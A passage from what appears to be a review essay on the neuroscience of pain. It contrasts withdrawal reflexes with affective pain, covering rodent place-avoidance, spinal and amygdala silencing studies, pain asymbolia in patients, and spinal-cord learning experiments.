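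A withdrawal reflex cannot produce a high score, because nothing touches the paw during the final test. The rat has to connect the place with the injury, remember the connection and walk somewhere else. Researchers treat the score as a measure of aversion because they assume that an animal avoids a place only if something bad happened to it there. *Positive emotions and brain reward circuits in chronic pain* (2016) goes further and describes the unpleasantness of pain as the teaching signal from which animals learn to avoid harm.

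In 2001, Johansen, Fields and Manning used the test in *The affective component of pain in rodents* to study the anterior cingulate cortex, one of the regions whose activity tracks unpleasantness in human brain scans. They injected formalin, an irritant, into a hind paw. Rats with damage to the front of the anterior cingulate avoided the compartment paired with formalin less than other rats did. Damage further back had no such effect. During training, the rats with damage at the front lifted and licked the injected paw and flinched as much as intact rats did, so they evidently still received the signal from the paw.

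A later study, *Anterior cingulate cortex is crucial for contra- but not ipsi-lateral electro-acupuncture*, reports how long rats stayed in the paired compartment:

| Rats | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sham surgery, formalin | 305 s | 184 s |
| Cingulate lesion, formalin | 316 s | 365 s |
| Saline instead of formalin | 313 s | 286 s |

The rats with lesions did not reliably come to like the formalin compartment. They varied so much that the rise from 316 to 365 seconds was not statistically significant.

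A lesion could also lower the score by making rats worse at learning about places in general. Johansen and Fields addressed part of this concern in 2004. They injected an excitatory chemical into the front of the cingulate cortex while rats were in one compartment, and the rats later avoided that compartment although nothing had hurt their paws. Activity in this region can therefore be enough to make rats learn to avoid a place, which is hard to explain if the region only helps with memory.

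Another version of the test depends less on memory. *The anterior cingulate cortex and pain processing* (Fuchs, Peng et al., 2014) reviews experiments in which a rat can escape or avoid the stimulus during the session. In the usual arrangement, the researcher prods the rat's sore paw whenever the rat is in the dark half of a box and its healthy paw whenever the rat is in the bright half. Rats normally prefer the dark, so a rat that moves into the light is giving up its preferred side to spare the sore paw.

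### Spinal cells for licking and avoidance

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Identifying the pathways required for coping behaviours associated with sustained pain*, looked for a similar division in the spinal cord of mice. They killed the spinal cells marked by both Tac1 and Lbx1. Cells use Tac1 to make substance P, a signalling molecule common in pain pathways, and Lbx1 is active in the developing dorsal horn. Nociceptors use Tac1 too, so requiring both genes confined the damage to the cord.

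These mice no longer licked persistently after a skin pinch or a burn, and did not learn to avoid a place where they had experienced one, but every reflex tested was normal. Huang and colleagues compare them to people with damage to the middle of the thalamus, who can be indifferent to lasting pain. The comparison has some anatomical support, since the Tac1 cells connect to that part of the thalamus, both directly and through the parabrachial nucleus, a small group of cells in the brainstem.

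Huang and colleagues also found that, for mechanical stimuli, the reflexes required nociceptors with the receptor MRGPRD, while licking and similar behaviour required those with TRPV1, the heat and capsaicin receptor. This is better evidence for separate circuits than the effect of losing the Tac1 cells alone. A shared pathway with a higher threshold for licking might explain why licking disappears first, but not why losing a different set of cells removes the reflex.

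Polgár, Bell and colleagues (2020) were surprised that silencing Tac1 cells, the neurons that make substance P, left reflexes normal in mice. These cells are about a fifth of the excitatory interneurons near the surface of the dorsal horn, and killing a broader group of excitatory interneurons greatly weakens reflexes. In *Substance P-expressing Neurons in the Superficial Dorsal Horn*, they injected a virus into one side of the lower spinal cord of adult mice. In 12 mice, the virus made Tac1 cells produce part of the tetanus toxin, which stops a nerve cell from passing on its signal. In 11 others, it made them produce only a fluorescent protein. The researchers tested the mice without knowing which were which.

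The mice with silenced cells took longer to lift the paw from glass cooled with dry ice, and somewhat longer to lift it from a beam of heat. They responded normally when the researchers pressed a stiff filament against the paw. The opposite paw and the mice's balance on a rotating rod were unaffected, so the toxin had not made them clumsy or slow.

The two groups therefore agree about mechanical stimuli and disagree about heat and cold. Polgár and colleagues consider several explanations:

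- Killing cells and silencing them might have different effects. They think this unlikely, because an earlier comparison of the two methods in another type of spinal cell gave similar results.
- The methods reached different cells. Huang and colleagues also killed cells that had used Tac1 only during development. This might explain why their mice scratched less at an itchy chemical, which Polgár and colleagues did not find, but losing additional cells should not protect the reflexes.
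- Huang and colleagues' method left about 12 per cent of the Tac1 cells alive, and their mice showed small delays to heat and cold that were not statistically significant. The silencing may have been more complete.

The last explanation is the most plausible of the three, and it again suggests a shared pathway. If an eighth of the cells can sustain a nearly normal reflex but not a minute of licking, then the separation that Huang and colleagues found is partly due to how much signal each behaviour needs. But Polgár and colleagues did not test licking or place avoidance, so it is unclear how their mice compare. They also could not see the toxin's marker in the first eight of their 12 mice, and had to infer from the delayed responses that the toxin had reached the right cells.

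The Tac1 cells may also include two groups with different functions. Polgár and colleagues estimate that Tac1 interneurons outnumber Tac1 output neurons by about 50 to 1 in the surface layer of the dorsal horn. The interneurons might contribute to the heat and cold reflexes while the output neurons carry the signal behind licking and avoidance. Silencing one group at a time would test this.

### Cells that respond only when the stimulus lasts

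Barik, Sathyamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *A spinoparabrachial circuit defined by Tacr1 expression drives pain*, studied the pathway from the spinal cord to the parabrachial nucleus, focusing on cells that express Tacr1, the gene for the receptor that substance P acts on. When a drug activated these cells on one side of the lower cord, mice lifted, shook and licked the hind leg on that side for more than an hour, although nothing was touching it. They were so occupied with the leg that they did not scratch in response to a chemical that normally causes intense itching.

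Many of the spinal cells send fibres to a tiny cluster in the parabrachial nucleus whose cells also express Tacr1. Barik and colleagues found that the cluster's activity rose when they pinched a paw for several seconds or put the mouse on a plate at 55°C, but not when they pricked the paw, pressed it with a stiff filament or heated it briefly. Short stimuli like these are the standard ways to evoke withdrawal, so a mouse can evidently pull its paw away without any detectable response from the cluster.

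They then silenced the cluster with tetanus toxin in seven mice and compared them with eight controls. One test used a clip on a hind paw for up to about a minute, and another used an irritant from mustard oil. The silenced mice hardly shook or licked the paw in either test, and Barik and colleagues describe them as effectively ignoring the clip. A hot plate test was less informative because control mice did not try to jump off, so silencing could not reduce jumping.

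Barik and colleagues do not report withdrawal reflexes in the silenced mice, or test them for place avoidance. Their evidence about reflexes comes from mice in which they activated the cluster. These mice responded to heat no faster than usual, which fits a separate reflex circuit, but they flinched from a filament so fine that mice normally ignore it, and often moved away before it touched them. Barik and colleagues attribute this to a state of high alert. Whatever the cause, the cluster affects how easily a touch makes the paw move, as well as licking.

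### Silencing the amygdala

The amygdala lies deep in the temporal lobe, far from the spinal reflex circuit, so damage there is less likely to harm the reflex by accident. In *An amygdalar neural ensemble that encodes the unpleasantness of pain* (2019), Corder, Ahanonu and colleagues watched individual cells in the basolateral amygdala through miniature microscopes on the heads of nine mice. They pricked a hind paw or put a drop of hot or very cold water on it. About 24 per cent of the active cells responded to noxious stimuli, and the mice made more vigorous escape movements when these cells were more active. Sugar water activated a largely different set of cells.

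To test whether the mice needed these cells, the team pricked the animals' paws and used a genetic method to give the amygdala cells that responded a receptor that shuts them down when the mouse receives a certain drug. With the cells silenced, the mice still noticed the stimuli and withdrew the paw as readily as before, but they spent less time attending to the paw and made fewer attempts to escape. The drug had no such effect on mice without the receptor.

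Corder and colleagues then let the mice wander for an hour along a track that was painfully cold at one end and painfully hot at the other. Six mice that received salt water soon learned to avoid the ends. Seven mice with silenced cells entered the hot and cold zones more often and stayed longer, exposing themselves to more potential harm even though their reflexes were normal and they could leave at any time. This experiment comes closer than any of the patient cases to showing what a mammal loses when only the reflex protects it. The hottest zone was 48°C, which would take minutes to burn human skin, and withdrawal reflexes protect poorly against such slow harm. Mice given the drug still drank sugar water and were no bolder than usual on a raised maze, so the silencing had not made them generally listless or fearless.

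Corder and colleagues also injured the sciatic nerve in another set of mice, which made light touch enough to provoke withdrawal and escape. Silencing the relevant amygdala cells removed most of the escape and attention, while the mice withdrew their paws just as readily. When the floor of one of two chambers became cold, injured mice strongly avoided it, but those with silenced cells showed little preference. The sensitive reflex also persisted in Woolf's decerebrate rats, but these mice had lost only the activity of a small group of cells.

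The review *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) cites this experiment as evidence that the basolateral amygdala turns nociception into an emotional response. This interpretation goes somewhat beyond the results, since many of the cells also responded to bitter tastes, bad smells or loud noise. Only about 6 per cent of the imaged cells responded to noxious stimuli alone, and the silencing did not target them specifically.

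The experiments also do not divide behaviour in the same place:

| Study | What the researchers did | Withdrawal and other quick responses | Licking or attending to the paw | Avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johansen and colleagues | Damaged the front of the cingulate cortex | Normal | Normal | Reduced |
| Huang and colleagues | Killed spinal Tac1 cells | Normal | Persistent licking lost | Lost |
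| Polgár and colleagues | Silenced adult spinal Tac1 cells | Slower to heat and cold | Not tested | Not tested |
| Barik and colleagues | Silenced parabrachial Tacr1 cells | Not reported | Nearly lost | Not tested |
| Corder and colleagues | Silenced amygdala cells | Normal | Reduced | Reduced |

When Huang and colleagues killed the spinal cells, both licking and avoidance disappeared. Animals with cingulate lesions showed less avoidance but kept licking. Treating licking as a sign of unpleasantness, as many of these researchers do, is therefore risky. An animal could keep licking a paw that no longer bothers it, or the cingulate cortex might matter more for learning from unpleasantness than for the unpleasantness itself.

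Other researchers count anxiety as part of the emotional side of pain. *Distinct parafascicular neuronal ensembles mediate the sensory and affective dimensions* (2026) describes mice with a model of trigeminal neuralgia, a severe facial pain disorder. One group of cells in the parafascicular nucleus, part of the thalamus, mediated nociception. Another mediated pain-related anxiety and became involved later. The anxiety cells received signals through the parabrachial nucleus and sent signals back to it, forming a loop that sustained the anxiety. In Corder and colleagues' mice, by contrast, silencing the amygdala cells had no effect on anxiety. The term "affective" therefore covers different measurements in the two studies.

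### People who say it hurts and do not mind

Unlike a mouse, a person can say whether a stimulus is unpleasant. In 1928, the Viennese physicians Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel described pain asymbolia, a rare condition caused by brain damage. When they pricked their first patient's palm, she winced a little and said it hurt, then laughed and held out her hand for more. In 1988, the neurologists Marcelo Berthier, Sergio Starkstein and Ramón Leiguarda reported six patients with damage that included the insula. The patients could tell sharp from dull, but their emotional responses to painful stimuli were missing or inadequate.

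Unlike the silenced mice, these patients also withdrew weakly. Schilder and Stengel's patient never pulled her arm away forcefully, and Berthier and colleagues' patients withdrew little or not at all. The damage was in the brain, so the spinal circuit was presumably intact. The damage may have removed only the slower, partly deliberate movement that follows the reflex, but bedside testing cannot separate the two. It may instead have changed the brain's control over the spinal cord. In either case, asymbolia does not demonstrate a normal reflex without unpleasantness. Recordings from the patients' muscles would be needed to show which part of the withdrawal was missing.

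These patients protected themselves poorly. They offered themselves for further pricking, and those studied by Berthier and colleagues seemed unable to learn to protect themselves and did not react to threatening gestures or words. The reports describe hospital patients with recent and often extensive brain damage, some of whom had trouble understanding speech, so they give little evidence of how such a person would fare at home over several years.

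In *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain*, the philosopher Nikola Grahek took asymbolia to show that the components of pain can occur separately. In his terms, patients with asymbolia feel pain but are not in pain. They still sense its location and intensity, but it no longer matters to them or moves them to act. Grahek concluded that the remaining sensation is nearly inert. Under the IASP's definition, this sensation would not be pain.

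Colin Klein (not the Klein who wrote about decapitated frogs) disagrees in *What Pain Asymbolia Really Shows* (2015). He thinks the patients feel normal pain but have lost the capacity to care about their bodies. On his view, a pain is like a command to protect a part of the body, and someone who no longer cares about their body can receive the command without feeling pressure to obey it. His best evidence is the patients' indifference to threats. A raised fist causes no pain, so a missing component of pain does not obviously explain why they ignore it. A defender of Grahek could reply that the same brain system produces both the unpleasantness of pain and the alarm at a coming blow.

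The disagreement affects how to interpret the mouse results. If Corder and colleagues had produced the indifference Klein describes, the mice should have been careless about bodily danger in general. They still kept to the sheltered parts of the raised maze, which suggests a narrower loss, closer to what Grahek describes. But the maze is a weak test, because fear of open spaces is not much like reacting to a raised fist.

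Surgeons have sometimes deliberately produced a milder version of the condition. According to *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Refractory Chronic Pain*, early patients whose surgeons cut into the anterior cingulate to relieve chronic pain had intact bodily sensation but lacked emotional reactions to painful stimuli, without becoming emotionally flat in general. This fits with the rats that licked a sore paw but did not avoid the place. In 1999, Markus Ploner and colleagues described the reverse case, a man whose stroke had damaged the somatosensory cortex. When they heated his hand with a laser, he reported something clearly unpleasant that he wanted to avoid, but could not say what it was like or exactly where it was.

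The human evidence on the amygdala is harder to use. Corder and colleagues cite work on people with amygdala damage who detect noxious stimuli but do not find them unpleasant, including a 1985 study of H.M., who lost the ability to form new memories after surgeons removed parts of both temporal lobes. *Amygdala Plasticity and Pain* reports that he did not perceive even the strongest heat as painful, whereas asymbolic patients generally say that noxious stimuli hurt. He had also lost the front of the hippocampus and neighbouring cortex, and he was poor at reporting hunger, so he may have had a general difficulty in judging the state of his body. He did not accumulate the injuries typical of people who feel no pain. His nociceptive pathways were intact, so his reflexes may have protected him, but other people also looked after him.

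### Learning from a negative signal

An animal's avoidance of a place does not show that it suffered there, and the silencing experiments do not settle whether it did. The silenced cells might carry only the signal that marks the place as bad, in which case silencing them would end the avoidance whether or not the animal had ever felt anything.

*Positive emotions and brain reward circuits in chronic pain* notes that flies, rodents and humans all learn to prefer a cue that accompanied the end of a noxious stimulus. If this preference proves that a rat felt relief, it also proves that a fly did. Some people would accept that, but anyone who doubts that flies feel anything needs other evidence that rats feel relief.

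In *Automated and rapid self-report of nociception in transgenic mice*, Black, Allawala and colleagues (2020) tried to get closer to a verbal report by breeding mice whose nociceptors respond to light and training five of them to lick a water spout within a second of a flash on the paw. The mice reported more than 90 per cent of strong flashes. They also licked after 31 per cent of harmless touches, but made reflex movements after only 15 per cent. During a session the mice became less willing to lick but flinched as readily as before, which suggests that motivation or attention affected the licking. Black and colleagues say that the task requires a conscious decision, but concede that a learned response might reflect only an association between the stimulus and the reward.

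Place avoidance is better evidence of aversion than this task, because the researcher does not reward the rat for leaving, so the formalin itself has to make the place aversive. To infer that the rat feels something unpleasant, researchers rely on people with damage to corresponding parts of the brain, who say that a stimulus no longer bothers them. This inference is reasonable for the cingulate cortex, where rats and surgical patients changed in similar ways. It is weaker for the amygdala, where much of the human evidence comes from patients whose results are as hard to interpret as H.M.'s, and for the spinal Tac1 cells, because no known injury in people removes just those cells.

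## Learning in spinal and decerebrate animals

Experiments on animals with a severed spinal cord show that the cord can learn without the brain. Below the cut, the reflex grows or fades with experience, one stimulus can come to signal another, and the leg can come to hold a position in which it isn't shocked. Reflexes are therefore not fixed, and learning is not confined to the brain, as Corder and colleagues' results seem to suggest. Their mice kept their reflexes but no longer avoided the painfully hot and cold ends of a track. However, all the learning seen below the cut modifies a movement that the animal could already make. Nobody has shown that an animal without a forebrain can learn an arbitrary new action to avoid harm.

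### Habituation, sensitization and warning signals

If a researcher repeats a moderate stimulus below the cut, the leg bends less and less (habituation). A single strong stimulus makes the reflex stronger (sensitization). *Maladaptive spinal plasticity opposes spinal learning and recovery in spinal cord injury* (Ferguson, Huie and colleagues, 2012) reviews the early experiments. Researchers ruled out adaptation of the nerve endings in the skin and changes at the junction between nerve and muscle as causes of habituation, which left the connections among interneurons as the probable site. P. Groves and Richard Thompson then attributed habituation and sensitization to different groups of interneurons. A repeated stimulus can start both processes, and the response depends on which is stronger.

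Woolf found in decerebrate rats that sensitization can last well after the stimulus ends. It can also occur without the brainstem. Grau, Hudson and colleagues (2024) write in *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* that spinal animals with capsaicin on one hind paw withdraw from filaments too fine to excite nociceptors.

Habituation stops the leg from reacting to things that do no harm, and sensitization makes it react sooner once harm has occurred. Both result from the stimulus itself, regardless of what other event came before it. Reacting to a warning would protect the leg better, but the cord would have to register that one event precedes another.

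Thompson and his students tested whether the spinal cord can learn without the brain, using Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal repeatedly experiences a weak cue followed by a strong stimulus. They cut the spinal cord at chest level and stimulated two nerves in the leg. Weak stimulation of the saphenous nerve, the cue, at first bent the leg only slightly, while strong stimulation of the peroneal nerve bent it vigorously. After repeated pairing, the cue alone bent the leg more than it did in animals that had received the two stimuli at separate times. Reversing the order of the stimuli produced no learning, and the learned response faded when researchers repeatedly gave the cue alone.

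A drug that blocks the NMDA receptor disrupted this learning. The receptor opens fully only when one nerve cell releases its transmitter while the next is already active. Many forms of learning in the brain also depend on the receptor.

Sceptics have pointed out that the cue already bent the leg a little before training, so the pairing strengthened an existing response rather than creating a new link. Ferguson and colleagues describe a similar experiment, which paired weak stimulation of the thigh with strong stimulation of the sole, as "pairing-specific enhanced sensitization". In their 2024 review, Grau and colleagues reply that the standard laboratory examples of associative learning have the same feature. An animal that learns to blink at a tone because a puff of air follows it already has some tendency to blink at the tone before training. This is a fair point about the mechanism, but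 it does not widen the range of warnings available to an isolated cord. The cord receives no signals from the eyes or ears, so the sight of a flame cannot become a cue.

A signal that has been paired with harm can also weaken the reflex. Grau's group gave spinal rats 30 pairings of a weak shock to one hind leg with an intense shock to the tail. Afterwards, the rats' tails withdrew from heat more slowly with the weak shock than with a control shock, which the rats had received equally often but never together with the intense one.

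The group also found two effects that psychologists usually attribute to attention. Spinal rats that had already received the cue alone learned less once the pairing began, and presenting a strong cue together with a weak one reduced learning about the weak one. Because these effects occur in a spinal cord cut off from the brain, finding them in an intact animal is not in itself evidence of attention.

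### Shocks that depend on the position of the leg

Learning to avoid harm is a form of instrumental learning, in which a response changes because of its consequences. Horridge devised a test for this in headless insects. One insect, the master, received a shock to its leg whenever the leg was down. Its partner, the yoked insect, received the same shocks at the same times, regardless of its own leg's position. Only the master came to hold its leg up.

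Buerger and Fennessy later reported a similar difference between master and yoked rats with severed spinal cords, but Church and Lerner objected that a machine with no memory could produce it. Suppose each leg drops about two seconds after a shock lifts it, sometimes a little sooner or later. When the master's leg drops first, a shock immediately lifts both legs. When the yoked leg drops first, it stays down until the master's leg also drops and triggers a shock. The yoked leg therefore spends more time down, although neither rat has learned anything.

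Grau, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Impact of Behavioral Control on the Processing of Nociceptive Stimulation*, explain how they redesigned the experiment to answer this objection. Ferguson, Huie and colleagues (2012), in *Central nociceptive sensitization vs. spinal cord training*, give the procedure in most detail:

1. A surgeon cuts the spinal cord of an anaesthetised rat at the second thoracic vertebra (T2), in the upper back. The researchers inspect the cut during surgery, check afterwards that the rat is paralysed below the forepaws and does not cry out when they shock its leg, and examine some of the cords after death.
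2. The next day, three rats lie in tubes with their hind legs hanging free. A wire attached to one hind paw dips into salt water whenever the leg extends, which completes an electrical circuit.
3. The researchers adjust the current for each rat until a single shock to the tibialis anterior lifts the foot with a force of 0.4 newtons, about the weight of a 40-gram object.
4. For 30 minutes, the master rat receives a shock whenever its wire touches the water, and the shock ends when the leg lifts (after at least 80 ms). The yoked rat receives the same shocks regardless of its leg's position, and the third rat receives none.

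The main change was in the measure. Instead of comparing time in the water, Grau's group calculated the average length of each flexion, minute by minute:

flexion duration = (60 − seconds in the water) ÷ (number of flexions + 1)

If a rat touches the water 29 times in a minute for 0.08 seconds each, its computed flexion duration is about 1.9 seconds. If it later touches the water only five times, the duration rises to about 9.9 seconds. Church's memoryless machine would not show this rise, because its leg drops back just as soon at the end of the session as at the beginning. The master machine would, if anything, have shorter flexions than its yoked partner, because it bends its leg more often.

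After the first session, the researchers tested all three groups with shocks the rats could control. They first reset the current and the depth of the wire so that every rat began with an equally strong flexion.

| Rats | Flexion duration in the first session | Flexion duration when every rat could control the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Master | Rose progressively | Rose faster than in unshocked rats |
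| Yoked | Did not rise | Did not rise |
| Unshocked | No shocks given | Rose progressively |

The master rats' faster relearning shows that the training had a lasting effect. Grau and colleagues had expected the yoked rats to learn at about the same rate as the unshocked ones, but the yoked rats failed to learn at all. They were still responsive, bending their legs more often than any other group, so they repeatedly experienced the relation between lowering the leg and receiving a shock. The researchers compare this failure to learned helplessness, in which intact animals that could not control earlier shocks later fail to escape shocks they could control.

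The cord also learned only when the shock current was in a middle range. Weak shocks soon lost their effect through habituation, and very strong ones made the master rats respond mechanically, much as Church's machine would. This limit may be one reason earlier experiments gave inconsistent results.

### What transfers to new tests

In *Metaplasticity and behavior* (Grau, Huie and colleagues, 2014), controllable shock to one leg made later learning easier in the opposite leg as well, and uncontrollable shock impaired learning in both legs. A change confined to the muscles of the shocked leg could not explain these effects.

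The group then replaced the yoked rat's partner with a computer that delivered 80 ms shocks at irregular intervals averaging two seconds. About 180 shocks over six minutes impaired learning for up to 48 hours, whether the shocks went to the leg or the tail. Cutting the sciatic nerve, which carries the leg's signals, or numbing the spinal cord beforehand prevented the impairment.

After uncontrollable shock, the rats' paws responded more readily to touch, so the shocks had not numbed their reflexes. The total amount of shock did not explain the learning impairment either. Six minutes of continuous shock to the tail suppressed the withdrawal reflex but left learning intact, and it prevented the impairment that irregular shocks would otherwise have caused.

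An open wound is more like the yoked rat's situation than the master's, because its signals continue wherever the animal puts its leg. Capsaicin in one hind paw impaired learning in the opposite leg 24 hours later. Ferguson and colleagues tested six rats with formalin and six without it, and found that formalin also impaired later learning. After an injury, then, a spinal rat's leg may be quicker to withdraw but less able to learn which position avoids further harm. Training with controllable shock beforehand protected later learning from the effects of uncontrollable shock. Shock and capsaicin impaired learning if the hind legs were extended at the time, but not if they were bent.

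### The start of the shock drives the learning

A master rat might keep its leg up because lowering it starts the shock, or because lifting it stops the shock. Grau's group distinguished these explanations by delaying the shock's start, its end, or both. The rats did not learn when both were delayed by 100 ms. Delaying only the end by 100 ms made no difference, but delaying only the start disrupted learning.

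Lowering the leg brought on a shock, and the legs came down less often. Psychologists call this punishment, or passive avoidance, so it is misleading to say that the rats learned to escape the shock. Grau and colleagues speculate that learning from the end of a shock may require the brain.

The finding also suggests that signals from the muscles and joints, which indicate the leg's position, could act as a Pavlovian cue for the master rat but not the yoked rat. The master's shock always starts when its leg reaches the same position, whereas the yoked rat's leg may be up when one shock starts and down when the next does. As gravity draws the master's leg back towards the position where the shock starts, the cue would trigger a partial flexion and slow the fall. A late start to the shock would spoil the cue by letting the leg move on before the shock came.

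On this account, the cord only has to strengthen its response to a position signal that regularly coincides with a noxious one. It does not need to represent how an action relates to its consequence. This makes the result easier to believe, but it also limits what the result implies. The cord learns because the shock already bends the leg, and bending is also the movement that avoids the next shock.

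### Separate nerve cells for learning and recall

Experiments on mice have begun to identify the nerve cells involved. In *Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation*, Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues (2024) used a similar procedure in mice whose spinal circuits worked in isolation from the brain. RIKEN, the Japanese institute where the senior researcher Aya Takeoka works, describes the training in *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought*. Each experimental mouse received electrical stimulation when its hind leg drooped too far, and a control mouse received the same stimulation regardless of its leg's position. Within ten minutes, only the experimental mice were holding their legs up.

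The researchers then tested six kinds of genetically altered mice, each with a different set of spinal neurons disabled. Learning failed without inhibitory neurons in the dorsal horn, particularly those that express the gene Ptf1a. *Two distinct inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall* (Bichara, 2024) reports that these neurons became more active during learning and stayed active. They altered the signals passing through the spinal cells that receive input from A-delta and C fibres. Lavaud and colleagues think that this makes the cues linked to limb position stand out. The mouse results fit well with the 2012 suggestion by Grau and colleagues that much of the learning takes place on the sensory side of the cord.

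Remembering the response required different cells than learning it. The day after training, the researchers reversed the roles, so that the former control mouse now determined when the stimulation came. The trained mice still kept their legs up. Silencing the Ptf1a neurons made no difference, but silencing neurons that express the gene En1, in the ventral part of the cord near the motor neurons, made the mice behave as if they had never learned. Lavaud and colleagues identify the critical En1 neurons as Renshaw cells, which are excited by motor neurons and inhibit them in return. When the researchers repeated the original training, ordinary mice raised their legs faster than on the first day, and exciting the En1 neurons increased that speed by 80 per cent.

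RIKEN says the cord associates "an unpleasant feeling" with the position of the leg, but the experiment recorded leg positions and nerve activity and gave no information about feeling. In Grau's rats, the T2 cut prevented the signals from reaching the brain, so the group says the animals perceived no pain.

After training, some of the rats' learned posture no longer depended on the spinal cord. Grau and colleagues report in their 2024 review that, after 30 minutes of training, the leg stayed up even when they numbed the cord, cut the sciatic nerve or removed the segments that the learning had needed. The leg dropped when they applied curare, which blocks the chemical signal from nerve to muscle, so training had apparently strengthened the junction between nerve and muscle. The shocks in these experiments go directly into the muscle, and stimulating the nerve and muscle together prolonged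 flexion without any input from the cord.

A change in the muscle does not explain all of the learning. Cutting the sciatic nerve or numbing the cord before training prevented the rats from learning, and effects on the opposite leg must pass through the cord. But the change does make a leg held up at the end of a session weaker evidence of a memory in the cord. The mouse study provides stronger evidence, because silencing spinal neurons the next day removed the learned behaviour.

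The brain can also cause lasting changes in the spinal cord. Jonathan Wolpaw's group rewarded monkeys with fruit juice when an electrically evoked version of the stretch reflex changed in size, for example when it became stronger. After long training, the researchers cut the cord above the reflex circuit, and the change remained. The kind of effect Lotze proposed to explain the decapitated frog can therefore occur, at least for the size of a reflex.

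### How the reflex learns which way to pull

Before any injury, ordinary movement helps match each muscle to the patch of skin it can protect. Growth factors guide the first nerve connections to roughly the right places, but at birth, stimulating one patch of skin can activate several muscles. According to *Changing Balance of Spinal Cord Excitability and Nociceptive Brain Activity*, young rat pups are more likely to flick the tail towards a noxious stimulus than away from it.

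The pattern sharpens between about the eighth and fourteenth days after birth, when pups twitch spontaneously. A twitch moves the limb and deforms particular patches of skin, so a touch signal reaches the cord just after the muscle contracts. The order and timing of the two events let the cord adjust the connections between that skin and that muscle, a process researchers call somatosensory imprinting. Blocking the NMDA receptor prevents this adjustment.

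The best evidence that the feedback matters comes from experiments that altered it. *Sensory feedback synchronizes motor and sensory neuronal networks* reports that after Schouenborg's group gave pups false touch signals during their twitches, the pups' withdrawal reflexes made more errors. *Postnatal Temporal, Spatial and Modality Tuning of Nociceptive Cutaneous Flexion Reflexes* reports that the reflex does not mature normally without touch input, and that raising pups amid constant tactile "noise" prevents nerve endings in the dorsal horn from organising normally.

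Reviews differ on the exact rule behind this tuning. Grau and colleagues describe it as Hebbian, meaning that connections strengthen between cells that are active together. The Schouenborg model uses an anti-Hebbian rule, which works on feedback that arrives after the motor cells have fired. A useful withdrawal takes the load off the skin, so a rule that strengthened the connection from any skin pressed during a movement could make the muscle push towards the stimulus. This favours the anti-Hebbian rule, although both rules rely on the same feedback.

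Withdrawal reflexes also become more refined in people, but researchers have not found the cause. *Changing Balance of Spinal Cord Excitability and Nociceptive Brain Activity* describes recordings from a thigh muscle in 32 infants. The reflex was smaller and shorter in infants of greater gestational age, with its duration falling by about 0.3 seconds per week. In preterm infants, even light touch can trigger withdrawal, sometimes in both legs. *Postnatal Temporal, Spatial and Modality Tuning of Nociceptive Cutaneous Flexion Reflexes* proposes that this sensitivity provides the touch signals needed to tune the reflexes. This is plausible, but the infant recordings show only that reflexes change with age.

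Harmless touch provides the feedback that tunes the rat's withdrawal reflex, so a pup can learn which way to pull its foot without burning it. A reflex that is fixed in the adult can therefore have been learned without pain.

Cutting the cord at chest level prevents the tuning in young animals and undoes it after it has formed. The limb then becomes more likely to move towards a noxious stimulus. This helps to explain why the muscles' receptive fields spread after a cord injury. The spinal circuit can produce an accurate withdrawal on its own, but it seems to need fibres from the brain to stay accurate over time. Grau's rats learned to hold up a leg within a day of the cut, so their success does not show that the cord keeps its other protective skills for months.

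### What an animal can learn without a forebrain

Much of the controversy over spinal learning comes from the difference between modifying a reflex and acquiring a new action. Grau and colleagues call their result instrumental because the rats' behaviour changed according to its consequences. They do not call it operant, the psychologist B. F. Skinner's term for behaviour that no stimulus forces, such as pressing a bar. They accept that they could not use the same shock to train a spinal rat either to extend or to bend its leg, as they chose, or train it with a variety of rewards.

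Stimuli other than shock may also produce learning. *Spinal dI3 neurons are involved in sustained motor adaptation*, a preprint, describes mice with severed spinal cords whose hind legs came to rest higher when stimulation of the saphenous nerve depended on the height of the toe. The researchers set the current to excite touch fibres but not nociceptors. The effect disappeared when they silenced a class of spinal neurons called dI3. A lasting change of posture therefore does not require a damage signal, although the change was again a raised leg.

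Animals that keep more of the nervous system can learn in more ways. Tomaz, Faria and colleagues, in *Modelos neurobiológicos no estudo dos processos de aprendizagem*, removed the whole forebrain of rats except the hypothalamus, which left them almost but not strictly decerebrate. A rat placed head-down on a slope tends to turn and climb, and in the "up-hill" test it receives a shock for doing so. The operated rats learned to hold back after one trial. They did not learn to escape from water by swimming to a platform, but rats that had lost only the cortex did.

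The up-hill test only requires the rat to suppress a postural response it would otherwise make, whereas the water task requires it to find the platform, connect reaching it with relief from the water, and go there again. The success of the decorticate rats suggests that the thalamus and other deep forebrain structures, rather than the cortex, support this kind of learning.

A rat might also fail to reach the platform because it cannot perform the movements. *Neurological tests and behavioral deficits in chronic thalamic and chronic decerebrate rats*, by Grill and Norgren, makes this less likely. It reports that decerebrate rats ran, jumped and climbed with good coordination when someone pinched the tail or squirted water on the fur. But the animals did almost nothing spontaneously except groom, and a rat that does not explore may never reach the platform for the first time and so have no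 success to learn from. The swimming result therefore does not show whether the rats were unable to learn the escape or never discovered it.

*Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* makes the stronger claim that avoidance learning needs the cerebrum, citing the failure of decerebrate rats to learn to avoid electric shock. Applied to all avoidance learning, this claim conflicts with the up-hill result and with the spinal rats that learned to keep a leg out of the water. It is more defensible for the tasks the paper discusses, in which intact rats avoid part of a cage or press a lever to stop a shock. In these tasks, a rat must leave a place or perform an action that the shock does not itself trigger.

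In the same paper, intact rats escaped from a cold surface at about 16°C, while the reactions that the brainstem organises, such as licking the paw or jumping, began only below 5°C. An animal that relied on brainstem reflexes instead of such learning would stay on the surface through about 11 more degrees of cooling, and might not react until the cold was close to damaging its skin.

Nobody has yet shown that an animal without a forebrain can learn to stay away from a place where it was harmed, to avoid a dangerous object that it sees or smells before contact, or to perform an arbitrary action that prevents a shock. The up-hill test comes closest, but those rats still had a hypothalamus and needed only to stay put. Testing whether decerebrate rats lack the ability to learn such things would require a rat that explored enough to encounter both the safe and the harmful option.

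## Arguments and models of what felt pain adds

If a limb can pull away from a flame without any feeling, it is not obvious why animals also feel pain. Most attempts to explain pain identify kinds of protection that a withdrawal reflex cannot provide and attribute them to pain. Whether this protection requires a feeling, or only a signal with the same effects, is a separate question.

### What a withdrawal reflex leaves undone

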